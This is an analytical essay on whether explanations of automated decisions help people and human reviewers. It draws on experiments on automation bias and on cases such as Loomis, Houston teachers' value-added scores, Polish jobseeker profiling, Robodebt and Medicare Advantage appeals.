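Whether it can do so depends partly on what the model reads. If a language model decides on 21 recorded facts, the bank can change them one by one and see how the decision changes, much as AlMarri and colleagues did. The bank would not know how the network works, but it could tell the applicant, based on a test, that the model would have approved the application if the bureau file had been correct. That seems a usable reason, and the AP's doubts look too sweeping for this kind of case. They are more convincing when the model reads free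 text, such as a caseworker's notes or a job applicant's letter. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* points out that many attribution methods need separate, clearly defined inputs. A letter has no obvious list of facts to change.

Explanation cards are a compromise in which the provider tests an explanation and states how far it holds. The sample loan card tells an applicant without savings that 100 Deutschmarks or more in a savings account would bring approval, but that this advice no longer holds if she opens a checking account. For the doctor using the heart disease model, Günther and colleagues take the 50 most similar patients, vary each one's age, and draw a band around the resulting changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the plot as showing how the prediction changes with age if the band is narrow, but not if it is wide.

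Günther and colleagues suggest that such cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI Act. The proposal fits the view that the law should require usable reasons, and improves on it by making the company show that its reasons are usable. They acknowledge that a card cannot make every explanation usable. A bank may run the tests and find that no simple statement about the refusal holds for even slightly different applicants. It would then know, before sending any letters, that it could not explain the model's decisions, and under the AP's approach it should not let that model make them alone.

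## Whether explanations help human overseers catch errors

A credit officer can read an accurate explanation of why a model refused an applicant, find it sensible and sign the refusal, even though the model relied on a false record. People who think overseers need to understand the system expect explanations to help reviewers find more of its mistakes, while those who would govern oversight and transparency separately expect explanations to help much less. Researchers have tested this many times, usually by comparing participants who see only a system's recommendations with others who see the same recommendations and explanations for them. The results depend partly on what the researchers count as help.

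### Fewer errors, but fewer people rescued

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing 1,000 loan applicants, and 100 of the refusals are wrong because the applicants would have repaid. Reviewers can overturn any of these recommendations.

| Reviewers | Wrong refusals overturned | Right refusals overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 |
| Without explanations | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 60 + 45 = 105 |
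| With explanations | 25 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 75 + 9 = 84 |

Explanations improve total accuracy. Reviewers with explanations get 91.6 per cent of decisions right, compared with 89.5 per cent for reviewers without them. Having no reviewers at all is slightly more accurate than having reviewers without explanations. Explanations also raise the share of reversals that are justified from 47 to 74 per cent. But reviewers with explanations approve only 25 wrongly rejected applicants instead of 40, so 15 people lose loans they should have had. The bank gains because it lends to 36 fewer people who would have defaulted.

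Which result is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrong refusal counts w times as much as a wrong approval, the harm is 60w + 45 without explanations and 75w + 9 with them, so explanations reduce harm only when w is below 2.4. A bank might put w below 1 for a small loan, because a default costs it more than a lost customer. For a benefit that pays a family's rent, w could be far above 2.4, and reviewers would then do better without explanations. If the reviewers also handled recommended approvals, they would overturn some sound ones, and explanations could prevent some of those mistaken refusals.

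Explanations can even raise accuracy without helping anyone tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose they make reviewers follow every recommendation more often by the same amount, δ, whether it is right or wrong. If the model is right in a share a of cases, accuracy changes by

δa − δ(1 − a) = δ(2a − 1)

which is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. With a model that is right in 90 per cent of cases, a rise of five percentage points in agreement adds four points of accuracy. A reassuring logo beside each recommendation would work just as well if it had the same effect on agreement. An experiment therefore has to report separately how often people reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

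### What earlier experiments found

People defer to machines even in their own field. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists. The EDPS also cites police in Durham, England, who often followed a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. This is weaker evidence of automation bias, because officers may sometimes have agreed with the tool for good reasons.

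Some early studies of explanations had encouraging results. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) lists several experiments in which explanations made people more accurate or helped them judge when to rely on AI. In one, Wang and Yin asked people to predict reoffending and found that showing how much each feature had contributed to the AI's prediction was especially useful to participants with some knowledge of the subject. But in another, on predicting incomes, Chen and colleagues saw a trend towards more over-reliance when feature-based explanations accompanied wrong predictions.

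*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) varied the number of features in a model and whether participants could see its workings. The researchers measured how well people could predict the model's outputs, how far they departed from them, and whether they noticed its errors. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its outputs. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

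In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, which the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Their choices were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS infers that simple explanations may encourage over-reliance. That is plausible, but the result as the EDPS reports it does not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the wrong recommendation.

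The EDPS uses this experiment to challenge the assumption that transparency and explainable AI improve oversight. It argues that explanation tools mostly clarify routine decisions and may not expose a model's limits in unusual cases, when people most need to intervene. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed model look legitimate. This is compatible with the EDPS's advice to give operators a rationale for each decision, because an officer can have a sound rationale and still not know that the model was trained on data from few similar applicants.

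A larger body of research suggests that review itself often lowers accuracy. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding people lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but when it was not, the combination did better than either alone. Human reviewers will therefore find it hard to improve on an accurate credit model's decisions, with or without explanations.

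### Used cars, incomes and school results

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that best separates the two kinds of rejection. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, whether sellers' asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings, with photographs, specifications and a recommendation from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the model was right about three quarters of them. Half the participants also read the model's explanations.

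People accepted correct recommendations in 74.6 per cent of cases with explanations and 69.9 per cent without. They rejected wrong ones in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In 1,000 such listings, explanations would prevent about 35 mistaken reversals, but reviewers would catch about six fewer errors. Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points. Even for that gain the evidence is modest, because it was statistically significant only on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.025). The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in the number of errors people caught.

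Participants overrode the model in 30.5 per cent of cases, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Average accuracy in the four groups ranged from 62 to 67 per cent, whereas always accepting the model's advice would have given 75 per cent. Explanations improved these participants' accuracy by discouraging bad overrides, which is useful but is not what people usually mean by catching the machine's errors.

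Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the model's two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and the other on the specifications. This made people more likely to accept the overall recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and they overrode 35.8 per cent of wrong recommendations instead of 41.9 per cent. The effect came from listings where the two verdicts agreed. Participants treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had made the model equally accurate when the verdicts conflicted. Agreement might be a good sign in a real system, but in this experiment, learning more about how the output arose led people to catch fewer errors, the opposite of what advocates of understanding the machine would predict.

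Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Their 320 participants predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student had passed a course. Each saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases. Some received no explanation, while others read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one.

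Accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups (p = 0.44), but people followed the predictions more often with neutral explanations than with none. Marusich and colleagues found that much of this increase came from wrong predictions, but they had not planned to analyze right and wrong predictions separately, so this finding needs confirmation. Their main result agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which they cite as showing that explanations based on features or rules often do not improve decisions more than the prediction alone does.

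Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with an explanation. The prediction improved their accuracy substantially, to 49.8 per cent, but the explanation did not improve it further (p = 0.960). Their average confidence rating still rose from 3.61 to 3.81. This design may understate the value of explanations, because participants had already answered twice before they saw one. At a bank, the extra confidence could help a hesitant officer override a bad recommendation, but it could equally make her surer of a refusal she should have questioned.

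The best format for an explanation may depend on the reader. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often people switched to the AI's answer after first choosing a different one. When the AI was wrong and gave a text explanation, people without experience of AI switched in 73.3 per cent of cases and experienced people in 36.9 per cent. With bar charts, experienced people switched to the wrong answer more often, in 59.0 per cent of cases. A bank that tested its explanations on its data scientists could therefore choose a format that misleads its credit officers.

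### Professionals who could see the bias

Most of these participants were members of the public. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. They ran the study in 2023 for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It took place online, although the EDPS calls it a field experiment. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and, for each pair, chose which one to hire for a task that involved adding numbers, or which one to lend money to. The applicants were real people who had already done the task or decided how much of a loan to repay.

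About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both. In the models' explanations, each characteristic had its own grade, so a recruiter could easily see, for example, two pluses beside "male" and two minuses beside "female". The researchers also told the professionals that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

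The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. On their own, they had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. They knew about the bias and saw it in the grades, but it still affected their choices.

The professionals often went against the model. Even when the overall grades differed by two points, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and add that people overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

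Everyone who saw a model's advice also saw its explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations reduced or increased the bias. It does show that a reviewer may understand an objectionable factor and still let it influence the decision. The professionals had a reason to do so, because their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed and the generic model was the more accurate of the two. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the model. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. These reviewers lacked a clear instruction to disregard gender and nationality, and an employer who wanted them to follow it.

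### Giving reviewers something to check

Explanations have reduced over-reliance in some circumstances. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that people are more likely to catch a wrong answer if the explanation makes it easier to verify. Mishra and colleagues cite similar research, which found that reliance depends more on whether a person can verify a claim independently than on whether an explanation is present.

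This would account for many of the disappointing results. An officer who reads that an applicant's "payment history indicates elevated risk" will find this just as reasonable whether the history is accurate or not. If the explanation cites a missed payment in March, she can check it against that month's bank statement in a few minutes.

She also needs evidence that the model did not have. Marusich and colleagues gave participants the facts the model had used to make its prediction, so they could only weigh the same information again. In the loan case, the bank statement is new evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) draws a similar distinction between two ways to reduce over-reliance. One is to encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, and the other is to help them understand the system and its reliability. A bank can do the first without explaining its model, for instance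 by putting the applicant's statements next to the bureau's file.

Telling overseers how reliable a prediction is may also help them more than giving a reason for it. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers, in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a model's prediction was. The EDPS also recommends confidence scores. An officer who sees that a prediction about an applicant is uncertain knows to spend more time on that file, even if she doesn't know the cause of the uncertainty.

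Even an easy check takes time. An officer who handles 60 refusals an hour has one minute for each, so she cannot spend five minutes checking a bank statement without neglecting other files. Some researchers have tried "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept the machine's answer. According to Mishra and colleagues, this reduces over-reliance but demands more effort.

Reviewers also need permission to act on what they find. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change a category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines for doing so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

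### From online tasks to caseworkers

The people in most of these experiments had little at stake. Mishra and colleagues paid participants £2.50 regardless of their answers, and nobody had to face the owner of a car they had misjudged. A caseworker may take more care because a family's income depends on her decision, or less because it is late on Friday and she has 30 files left. An online experiment cannot show which matters more.

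The car-price model was wrong about one listing in four, so participants had many chances to disagree with it. A bank's model may be wrong far less often, and a reviewer who has found no errors for a week may stop looking. Marusich and colleagues also told participants after every answer whether they had been right, whereas credit officers seldom learn whether a refusal was correct.

Caseworkers, however, can telephone the applicant, ask for a document or consult a colleague who remembers a similar case. These are some of the best ways to find a false entry, and they are not available in an experiment that limits people to fixed facts on a screen.

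Many public decisions also have no agreed right answer against which to score a reviewer. Three car experts can settle whether a price is reasonable. In hiring, however, the provider and the overseer may disagree about what a fair result would be, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out. It is then hard to tell whether an overseer who accepted the machine's choice was biased towards it or agreed with it. The paper suggests that, for now, expert testimony may be the only workable way to prove automation bias in a legal dispute.

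*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a large trial with caseworkers in their ordinary jobs. Child protection teams in a Colorado county had only minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran for 17 months.

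Children whose cases came with a score went on to have 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, also fell slightly, and the drop was just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those who were not, without investigating more families overall. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than they would have by following the score automatically, though nobody tried that in practice.

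The software did not explain why a particular child's score was high or low. But the workers knew what kinds of information the score used and what it predicted, and before the trial they practised on examples that showed when not to rely on it. They also knew about the new allegation, which the model did not take into account. A child with no previous contact with the agency could have a low score, but if the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse, state law required an investigation. A worker could overrule the score in such a case without knowing how the model weighed its inputs. The teams' notes suggest that having the score drew their attention to this kind of additional information, such as recent changes in the family.

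The trial compared teams with and without a score, so it cannot show whether explanations would have improved the results further. The workers decided in groups of about five and had to agree unanimously, which may have protected them from one person's deference or prejudice. A credit officer working alone has no colleagues to consult and often has no information that the model lacks. Still, these professionals used an unexplained score well in real cases with serious consequences.

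### Separate duties and different explanations

The experiments give little support to the claim that reviewers catch errors because they can see how an output arose. The two experiments by Mishra, Marusich and their colleagues are open to the objection that the explanations, written by the same language model that had made the recommendation, may not have been faithful. That objection does not apply to people who saw the workings of a readable model, because they had a faithful account of it and still became worse at noticing its large mistakes.

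A legislature therefore has good reason to make explanation and oversight separate duties, so that a bank cannot meet its duty to provide competent reviewers just by giving those reviewers explanations. But none of these experiments shows that people who know nothing about a system oversee it equally well, and the Colorado teams knew what their score predicted and what it left out. The evidence supports telling reviewers where the system is unreliable, what it did not consider and which entry they could check. Some of this belongs in an explanation, but many explanations now give only a plausible reason for the result.

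A bank can test its own review process, as Green would require public agencies to do. It could mix files with deliberate errors, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed, into its reviewers' ordinary work, then count how many of these errors they catch and how many sound decisions they overturn, with and without explanations. This works for false entries because the bank knows the right answer, but it would not show whether reviewers can recognise a poor estimate based on an accurate record.

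## What happens to people who get oversight or transparency alone

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a simple points table. The pass mark is 380, and the rule is:

points = 300 + 5 × (monthly income ÷ €100) − 40 × (missed payments)

An applicant earns €2,400 a month and has missed one payment. Her file shows two because a credit bureau mixed up her record with another woman's of the same name. She scores 300 + 120 − 80 = 340, and the bank refuses her. With a correct file she would score 380, just enough for approval.

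### One applicant under four arrangements

Suppose a bank's automated system refuses a woman a loan because of a false entry in her credit file. If the bank offers neither oversight nor transparency, she receives only the refusal. She may assume her income is too low. The false entry stays on her file, and the next lender to consult the credit bureau will find it.

Now suppose the bank employs a reviewer who can approve any loan but sees only the score. When the applicant asks him to reconsider, he sees 340. Someone who earns €1,600 and has missed one payment also scores 340, and so does someone who earns €800 and has missed none, so he can't tell that missed payments are the problem. If he approved everyone within 40 points of the pass mark, she would get the loan, but so would people whose 340 is correct. He could ask her for documents, but neither of them knows which ones matter, and a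 payslip would only confirm the part of the file that is already right. If he asks for everything and finds the namesake's missed payment, he will have obtained for himself the information the bank didn't give him.

In the third arrangement, the bank gives reasons but has no reviewer. It tells her that two missed payments lowered her score by 80 points, and gives their dates. She recognises only one of the dates, adds back 40 points and knows that she should have passed. Nobody at the bank has to read her reply. She is still better off than before, because she can ask the bureau to delete the entry and then apply again, much as refused applicants can under American credit law. But this works only because the bureau, a separate organisation, has a duty to correct its records, and she may have lost the flat or the car in the meantime.

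With both oversight and transparency, she sends the reviewer a bank statement and proof of her date of birth, which differs from her namesake's. He removes the entry, recalculates the score and approves the loan. This might take him ten minutes, and he doesn't need to know why a missed payment lowers a score by 40 points.

### The same score with an accurate file

A second applicant also earns €2,400, but she really has missed two payments, so her score of 340 follows correctly from the table. The table's deduction for missed payments, however, is too large, because the bank's developers estimated it from loans made during a recession, when a missed payment was a much stronger sign of trouble. Today the right deduction would be 20 points, so she should have scored 380.

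She gets the same reasons and the same reviewer as the first applicant. She agrees that she missed both payments. The reviewer checks the dates, finds them correct and confirms the refusal. Both protections have worked as intended, and she still has no loan. She could object that 40 points is too harsh, but she has no evidence for this, and he can't judge whether it is from one file. If he approves her out of sympathy, everyone else will still lose 40 points under the same table.

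Someone with the bank's repayment records could find the error. A borrower can reach exactly 380 points with an income of €1,600 and no missed payments, €2,400 and one, or €3,200 and two. If the weights are right, these three groups should repay equally often. If 90 per cent of the first group repay and 96 per cent of the third, the table deducts too much for missed payments relative to income. The bank could then change the deduction and rescore everyone it has refused, including people who never complained. This is institutional oversight, and it requires bulk data that neither the applicant nor her reviewer would need for a single case.

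### Hearings about a secret score

The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had full authority over his sentence. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from the COMPAS risk tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

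Loomis had much of what recourse requires. He knew about the score, he had a lawyer and an expert witness, and the judge could have disregarded COMPAS. He could also check the 21 answers about his record that came with the score, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court pointed out in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). One answer listed 12 previous arrests, and he could have objected if some of them had belonged to someone else with the same name.

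Loomis was not told how those answers produced a high score. The judge did not know either, because the company that makes COMPAS treats the weights as a trade secret. According to the company's guide, the scores rest largely on criminal history. The judge cited Loomis's history and his score as separate grounds for refusing probation. The judge may therefore have counted the same arrests twice, and without the weights nobody in the courtroom could work out how much extra weight those arrests received.

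Disclosing the weights would have let Loomis make that argument. It might not have shortened his sentence, because the judge later said he would have imposed the same one without the score. The weights also wouldn't have shown how well COMPAS predicts reoffending in Wisconsin. The state had not yet finished a study of that, and no defendant could do one for his own hearing.

The court relied on judges' discretion in a way that Green finds incoherent. It let them keep using the scores but required any sentencing report with COMPAS scores to include warnings that the weights were secret, that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. Such warnings are sensible, but Loomis's own report had already included one that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison, and the judge still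 cited the scores in ruling out probation. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges who consider such a tool to set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. A defendant could then appeal the judge's use of the score, though the score itself would remain unexplained.

A year later, a federal court in Texas was harder to satisfy. Houston's school district rated its teachers partly on "value added", an estimate of how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores using a method it kept secret from both the teachers and the district.

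Teachers facing dismissal in Houston had better hearing rights than most people who get oversight without transparency. They could bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses, present evidence to a hearing examiner and address the school board. But they could not use these rights to show that their algorithmic scores were wrong, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district did not check the scores it received, and it conceded that any teacher who tried to reproduce her own score would fail. The teachers' expert had also failed to reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

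A tiny error could change a teacher's rating. The district divided each score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and put everyone below −2 in the lowest of five categories. Teachers at −2.01 and −1.99 received different ratings even though the difference between them was not meaningful. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Twelve union members resigned, retired or took other posts without going through termination proceedings after the district moved to end their contracts over low scores.

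The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The controllers could question the laboratory's director, but the samples no longer existed and could not be retested, so an appeal court overturned their dismissals. The Texas court thought the teachers had the stronger case in one respect, because everyone accepts the method laboratories use to detect drugs, while the district itself admitted that academics were still arguing about value-added scores.

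Teachers in Houston lacked the evidence to test the reasons they were given, and only very extensive transparency would have supplied it. The district had told them that it could not recalculate one teacher's score alone, because SAS would have to repeat the analysis for the whole district, at the district's expense, and every other teacher's score might change. To check her own score, a teacher therefore needed the data behind everyone else's, including the test results of thousands of children she had never taught. An independent auditor would be better placed to receive such data, much as a court or supervisory authority can examine trade secrets under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But a hearing examiner would still have had no corrected score to replace the wrong one. He could only have ignored the wrong score, and the court did not believe that any examiner would feel free to do that under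 the district's policy.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas reasoned that if an agency bases such serious decisions on algorithms too secret for due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secrets alone, so it did not order SAS to reveal anything. The court was refusing to dismiss the teachers' claim before trial, not issuing a final judgment, and the case went no further. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reported a settlement that October. According to the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisal, and pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

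Loomis and the teachers both faced a secret formula and a human decision-maker. The Wisconsin court asked whether Loomis could dispute the result, while the Texas court asked whether the teachers could check it. The Texas court's question is better, because a person who can't check a score has little basis for disputing it. But the teachers lost their other argument, that the scores were too unreliable to have any rational connection with good teaching. The court replied that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". A right to verify the calculation would let people find wrong data and faulty code. It would not help a teacher if SAS had correctly calculated a score that still misrepresented her teaching, or the applicant who lost too many points for two real missed payments.

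### One override in a hundred

Polish jobseekers had a human reviewer but few other safeguards. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the profiling system job centres used from 2014 to 2019 drew on 24 pieces of information. Eight came from registration, including age, gender and disability, and the rest came from an interview at a computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to match each answer to a list. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) explains that each entry earned between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the jobseeker's profile.

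Suppose a woman said she couldn't take a job in the next town because the last bus left at six, and the clerk picked an option about unwillingness to travel. She would not learn which option he had chosen or how many points it carried, so she could not see the mistake. The consequences could be severe, because job centres offered hardly any help to people in the third profile, who made up about a third of jobseekers.

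Clerks had the formal power to change a profile, but early statistics suggest that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch attributes this mostly to lack of time, but also to fear of supervisors, though a rate that low could also mean that the profiles were nearly always right. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, considers not only caseworkers' cognitive limits but also the policies and organisations they work under. The clerks resembled the Uber staff who, an Amsterdam court found, played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, describes the general problem as giving reviewers responsibility for decisions but no power.

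In some offices the profile was only one part of a broader assessment, and some clerks adjusted it to suit what the jobseeker wanted. So whether a jobseeker got real oversight depended on where she lived.

Jobseekers had no way to make up for a passive clerk, because the law gave them no right to know how the system had classified them, to challenge the result or to demand human intervention. Many still complained under general administrative law. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* also concludes that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

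The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, later obtained part of the missing information by going to court under freedom of information law. It then published the interview questions and the scoring rules. People understood the system better, and some used the rules to game it. This is to be expected when people receive information but no procedure in which to use it, since a jobseeker who could not dispute a wrong profile could still choose her answers more carefully next time.

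A proper appeal would have corrected misrecorded answers, but not the rules. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on jobseekers were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their own assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, found that the algorithm diverged from the legislation it was supposed to apply. They had expected to trace this to programmers and statisticians, but the labour ministry and the employment services had largely made the decisions. A clerk could therefore have fully explained a jobseeker's profile to her while applying a rule that parliament never passed.

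Ending the system took several institutions. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. In the government's own evaluation, 80 per cent of job centres wanted it changed. The Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system used. The government then decided to abolish it. The successful objection was formal, and the ruling came four years too late for anyone the system had kept out of a training course in 2014.

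### A rule that anyone could check

Secrecy had little to do with the harm in Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency used a method simple enough to repeat on a pocket calculator. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year, then compared the average with the income the person had declared each fortnight while receiving benefits.

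The method goes wrong whenever income is uneven. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The agency would infer that she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she had declared nothing, and that it had overpaid her. Unless she could show what she had earned and when, sometimes from payslips several years old, the agency could demand the money back.

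Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. Lawyers in the responsible department had warned in 2014 that the proposal did not fit the legislation.

People who received a demand could ask for a review and then appeal to a tribunal, and some who did won. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, decided that averaging alone did not establish that a person owed anything. The agency did not appeal, and kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not easily rely on them. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated it as zero, and the court did not have to decide whether the method was lawful. The government conceded a second test case, brought by Deanna Amato, that November. By then it had unlawfully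 claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021.

The agency's letters explained the calculation badly, and clearer ones would have helped people who still had their payslips. But journalists and welfare groups had explained the flaw publicly by early 2017, and the scheme continued for almost three more years. Human review would have helped if reviewers had been required to get the fortnightly figures from employers before raising a debt. Reviewers told to accept the average would have approved the same debts, though more slowly.

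People had no remedy against the rule itself, because each successful challenge cancelled one debt and left the method in use. Several bodies could have stopped it, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The royal commission that reported in 2023 found that officials had misled him about the scheme's legal basis. Institutional oversight also depends on transparency, and here the Ombudsman needed an honest answer from the department he was investigating.

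### How many people appeal

Loomis, the Houston teachers and Masterton all had lawyers, but most people who receive a bad decision do nothing about it. Some of the best figures on this come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval in advance, called prior authorization, for some kinds of treatment. Insurers increasingly use software, including AI, to handle these requests, but the published appeal totals don't separate automated denials from denials by staff.

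The approximate numbers of appeals are calculated from the rates in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

| Stage | Requests in 2024 | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% |
| Appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% |

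These patients have both protections, because the insurer must give written reasons for a denial and reconsider it on request. Those who appealed usually got at least part of what they had asked for, but so few appealed that only about 9 per cent of all denials were fully or partly overturned. The share of patients who appeal has risen since 2019, when it was 7.5 per cent.

The success rate on appeal does not show that four fifths of all denials were mistaken, because patients and their doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, and KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked a document. But about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. If only one in ten would have been overturned on appeal, about 360,000 patients went without an approval they could have had, nearly as many as the appeals process helped.

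The newest figures, taken from insurers' own websites, show that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of non-urgent requests in 2025 and overturned 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). These figures cover different insurers and requests from the earlier ones, so they don't show that appeals became harder to win. Insurers don't have to publish counts, only percentages, so nobody can calculate from the new figures how many people appealed.

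Appeals succeeded less often in other parts of the American system. Insurers overturned 47 per cent of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. One difference is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Government inspectors have suggested that this makes insurers look more carefully at the first appeal. The comparison is rough, since the programmes cover different people and treatments, but the explanation is plausible because reviewers who know that an outsider will check their refusals have a reason to read the file.

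Successful appeals could also help patients who never appealed if the reversals exposed a faulty rule, such as a 14-day limit on rehabilitation that an insurer nearly always lifts on appeal. Outsiders can't look for such patterns yet because insurers do not have to publish which treatments they approved on appeal or why they reversed the denials. The federal agency that runs Medicare planned to begin collecting figures for each type of service in a 2026 pilot and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027.
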